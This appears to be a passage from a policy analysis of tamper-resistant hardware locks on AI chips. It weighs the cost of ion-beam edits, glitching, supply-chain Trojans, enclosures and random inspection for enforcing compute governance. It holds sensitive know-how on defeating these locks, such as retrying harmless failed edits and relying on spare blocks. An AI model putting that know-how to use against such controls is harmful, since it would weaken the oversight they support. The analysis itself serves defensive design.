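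The table shows why geometry alone is a weak defence: making each edit slightly harder matters much only if the attacker has to make many edits. Suppose smaller features reduce *p* from 0.999 to 0.99. The attacker's chance of success hardly changes on a chip with one lock, but on a chip with 1,000 locks it falls from about one in three to one in 23,000.

Redundancy also slows the attacker. At one hour per edit, making one edit on each of 10,000 chips would take 10,000 hours, or about 1.1 years on one instrument running continuously. Making 1,000 edits on each chip would take about 1,140 years. If Petrie's $1 billion project spent its whole budget on instruments at an illustrative $5 million each, leaving nothing for operators, it could buy 200 and finish in about 5.7 years.

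Editing the chips would also cost far less than buying them. At $365 an hour, the university rate quoted earlier for an ion-beam instrument and its operator, 10,000 one-hour edits would cost $3.65 million, while the chips would cost $300 million at an illustrative $30,000 each. If each edit took 24 hours and one chip in ten was ruined, the total, including the ruined chips, would be about $118 million. An instrument good enough for a 2 nm chip would probably cost more per hour, but even at ten times the rate, the one-hour edits would cost $36.5 million.

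So Ansari's claim doesn't hold for a chip that a single edit can unlock, provided that edit is possible. It does hold for a chip that needs 1,000 separate edits, which would cost $3.65 billion for 10,000 chips at the university rate. That is about twelve times the price of the chips, excluding the cost of any the attacker ruined.

### What the multiplication assumes

There is no public record of anyone building or attacking a chip with thousands of security blocks. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing more research and development, which on the paper's scale means they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The arithmetic therefore depends on untested assumptions.

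One assumption is that edits succeed or fail independently. Edits on the same chip share its preparation, so they are likely to go well or badly together. Suppose preparation leaves half the chips in excellent condition, with each edit succeeding 99.99% of the time, and slightly damages the other half, with each edit succeeding 98% of the time. The average success rate is still about 99%, but about 45% of the chips now survive 1,000 edits, compared with 0.004% if edits were independent.

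The formula also assumes that any failure is fatal, but some failed edits may leave the block unchanged, so the attacker can try again. Suppose nine edits in ten succeed and only one in a thousand does lasting damage. If the attacker can retry the harmless failures, the chance of getting through all 1,000 blocks is about 33%, compared with practically zero without retries.

Petrie writes in the introduction that an attacker must defeat every block, but in a later section that the attacker must defeat the majority. The difference could determine whether an attack succeeds, because makers already design large chips to work with some defective units switched off. Suppose a chip could do without any 20 of its 1,000 blocks. An attacker whose edits succeed 99% of the time would spoil about ten blocks on a typical chip, and more than 99% of the chips would still work. To prevent this, a designer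 would need to put the blocks in parts of the chip that have no spares. A block that routes data, which is Petrie's example, may meet that requirement better than a block inside one of many identical arithmetic units.

Finally, the blocks must differ in design as well as position, because a mistake in a shared design would affect every block. Petrie therefore suggests using several kinds of block on each chip, with different cryptography and physical layouts. An attacker could also try glitching, which means briefly disturbing a circuit to make it skip a check. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to do this to thousands of separate circuits. This is more convincing for a laser aimed at one block than for a change in the supply voltage, which can reach many blocks at once. The argument therefore depends on Petrie's further measures, which are random timing in each block and circuits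 that detect glitches.

The time estimate is more reliable than the success estimate. Even if every edit succeeded, 1,000 edits at an hour each would take about six weeks per chip. But an attacker who made the same edit thousands of times would probably get faster. At six minutes per edit, the 200 instruments would finish all 10,000 chips in about seven months. A designer who relies on the attack being slow should therefore include many more blocks than today's editing speeds seem to require.

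Ansari has a different worry, that 40,000 transistors may be too few for a block that also resists side-channel attacks and glitches. The circuit that checks signatures takes about 36,000, which leaves only about 4,000 for everything else. But even if a hardened block needed five times the 40,000, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of an H100's transistors, so the criticism affects how many transistors the design needs more than whether it is feasible.

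### Auditors need to see inside the chip too

Ansari considers physical editing a lesser threat from nation-states than supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker inserts a weakness during design, manufacturing or packaging. A weakness in the design appears in every chip made from that design. The attacker then doesn't need to edit the chips, so small features and thousands of blocks provide no protection.

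Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. This requires many of the same microscopes and preparation tools that a chipmaker's failure analysts use. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the complexity that hides a security feature from an attacker can also hide a Trojan, a malicious circuit, from a defender. If a chip's features were too small for any outside laboratory to examine, other countries would have to take the manufacturer's word for what was in it, which would make it hard to trust as a governed chip.

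Secretly changing a chip's design might be hard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing, who said that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, and that the change would need several layers of approval. These checks give some protection against a few dishonest employees, but much less against a state that controls the manufacturer.

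### What to keep off the chip

If small features only delay an attacker, designers should assume that someone will eventually be able to read or alter the chip, and limit what that person gains. One way is to store no secret worth reading. Petrie's main design does this well because each block holds only a public key, which an attacker could use to check licences but not to sign them.

Two of Petrie's alternative designs store secrets in antifuses to protect against a failure of public-key cryptography. Zonenberg and colleagues read this type of memory on a 40 nm chip. Petrie recommends giving each block its own secret, so that reading one secret doesn't unlock the other blocks. An attacker would then have to read many secrets on every chip.

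Chips that report on their own location or workload need a private key. If each chip has its own key, a verifier who learns that an attacker has read one can stop accepting that key without affecting the other chips.

### Enclosures that react

A second way to limit the damage is tamper response, in which the chip detects an intrusion and acts before the attacker can finish. Petrie and Aarne suggest surrounding the hardware with an alarm mesh, like those on some security chips. A chip that protects secrets can erase them, but a licensing lock that holds no secrets has to disable the chip itself. One option is to spread antifuses throughout the chip and permanently set them if the alarm goes off.

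The alarm needs power, so the enclosure needs a battery that works during shipping and storage. Another approach derives a key from small manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key. This works without a battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that someone might use laser probing to read the key as it passes through the chip's registers and wires. They propose designing the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without breaking it first. The enclosure then protects the chip from failure-analysis tools, and the size of the wires matters much less.

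An accelerator's enclosure also has to let heat out, so a coolant or a good heat conductor must cross the boundary. Another problem is hardware failure, which is common in large clusters. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. If nobody may open the enclosure, failed parts can't be repaired or replaced. A larger enclosure could include spare accelerators, but an attacker who got through it would reach many chips at once.

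Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost largely determines whether an attack can spread from one chip to thousands. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, was not designed with nation-state attackers explicitly in scope, and calls for new specifications that cover them.

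### Inspection

Inspection only has to detect tampering, not prevent it. Ansari argues that the right standard for governed chips is evidence of tampering, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than perfect protection. CNAS also suggests starting with tamper-evident chips in places that inspectors can visit, and working towards tamper-proof chips in later generations.

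Random inspection is more likely to detect tampering when an owner has altered many chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips carry visible signs of tampering and an inspector examines *m* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ. If an owner has altered 10,000 chips out of 100,000, an inspector who examines 30 has about a 96% chance of catching one. If the inspector recognizes only half of the altered chips, examining 59 gives about a 95% chance. An owner who has altered a single chip would almost certainly escape, so inspection is a better defence against unlocking chips in bulk than against the theft of one secret. The owner might also report altered chips as lost, so inspectors need a reliable register of how many chips there should be.

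Other checks don't depend on the AI chip's security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes separate devices that measure the chips' power use or record samples of the data passing between them. Engineers can add these devices to existing data centres and design them mainly for security, while AI chip designers may put performance first. The devices give less precise results because they infer from outside what a chip is doing, and good coverage might take one device per chip.

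An attack on this scale, with two hundred ion-beam instruments running day and night, would probably also require hundreds of trained operators, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that anyone involved in tampering might disclose it. Redundancy therefore makes an attack both slower and harder to keep secret.

None of this works if inspectors can't reach the chips. Petrie designed the off-switch partly for stolen or smuggled chips in unknown locations, where the chip and its enclosure have to resist tampering without the help of inspections.

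### Planning for a limited protected life

If small geometry delays an attack, the delay has to last as long as the chip matters, which may be longer than the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume. Petrie and Aarne use an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that implies a generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. Adding two years for the gap between generations gives 4.7 to 5.9 years from a chip's launch.

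Suppose a governed chip launches one year after its node enters volume production, and attackers learn to defeat its protections three years after production began. The chip is then protected for two years and exposed for another 2.7 to 3.9 years in which it could still contribute to frontier work. These dates are illustrative, but a delay of a few years could easily protect the chip for less than half the time it is useful for frontier work. The chip may remain useful even longer, since Ansari notes that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of AI performance.

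CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to achieve adequate hardware security. If they started now, the first chips might launch between 2028 and 2030 and remain useful well into the 2030s. Designers therefore have to anticipate the tools that laboratories will have by then, although little is publicly known about what laboratories can do today.

Changing the design regularly would help protect the chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs as well as fixing known weaknesses, so that one successful attack works on only a fraction of all chips. They also propose starting to test existing protections on FPGAs if AI chip designers won't cooperate. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding hardware security weaknesses in current AI chips. The tests and the prize would both give designers better estimates of how long a protection is likely to last.

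A limited life is easier to manage for a chip's reports on its own use than for a licensing lock. The verifier can announce in advance when it will stop trusting reports from a given generation of chips. A licensing lock can't be retired this way, because an owner who has altered a chip to run without a licence no longer needs anything from the authorizer.
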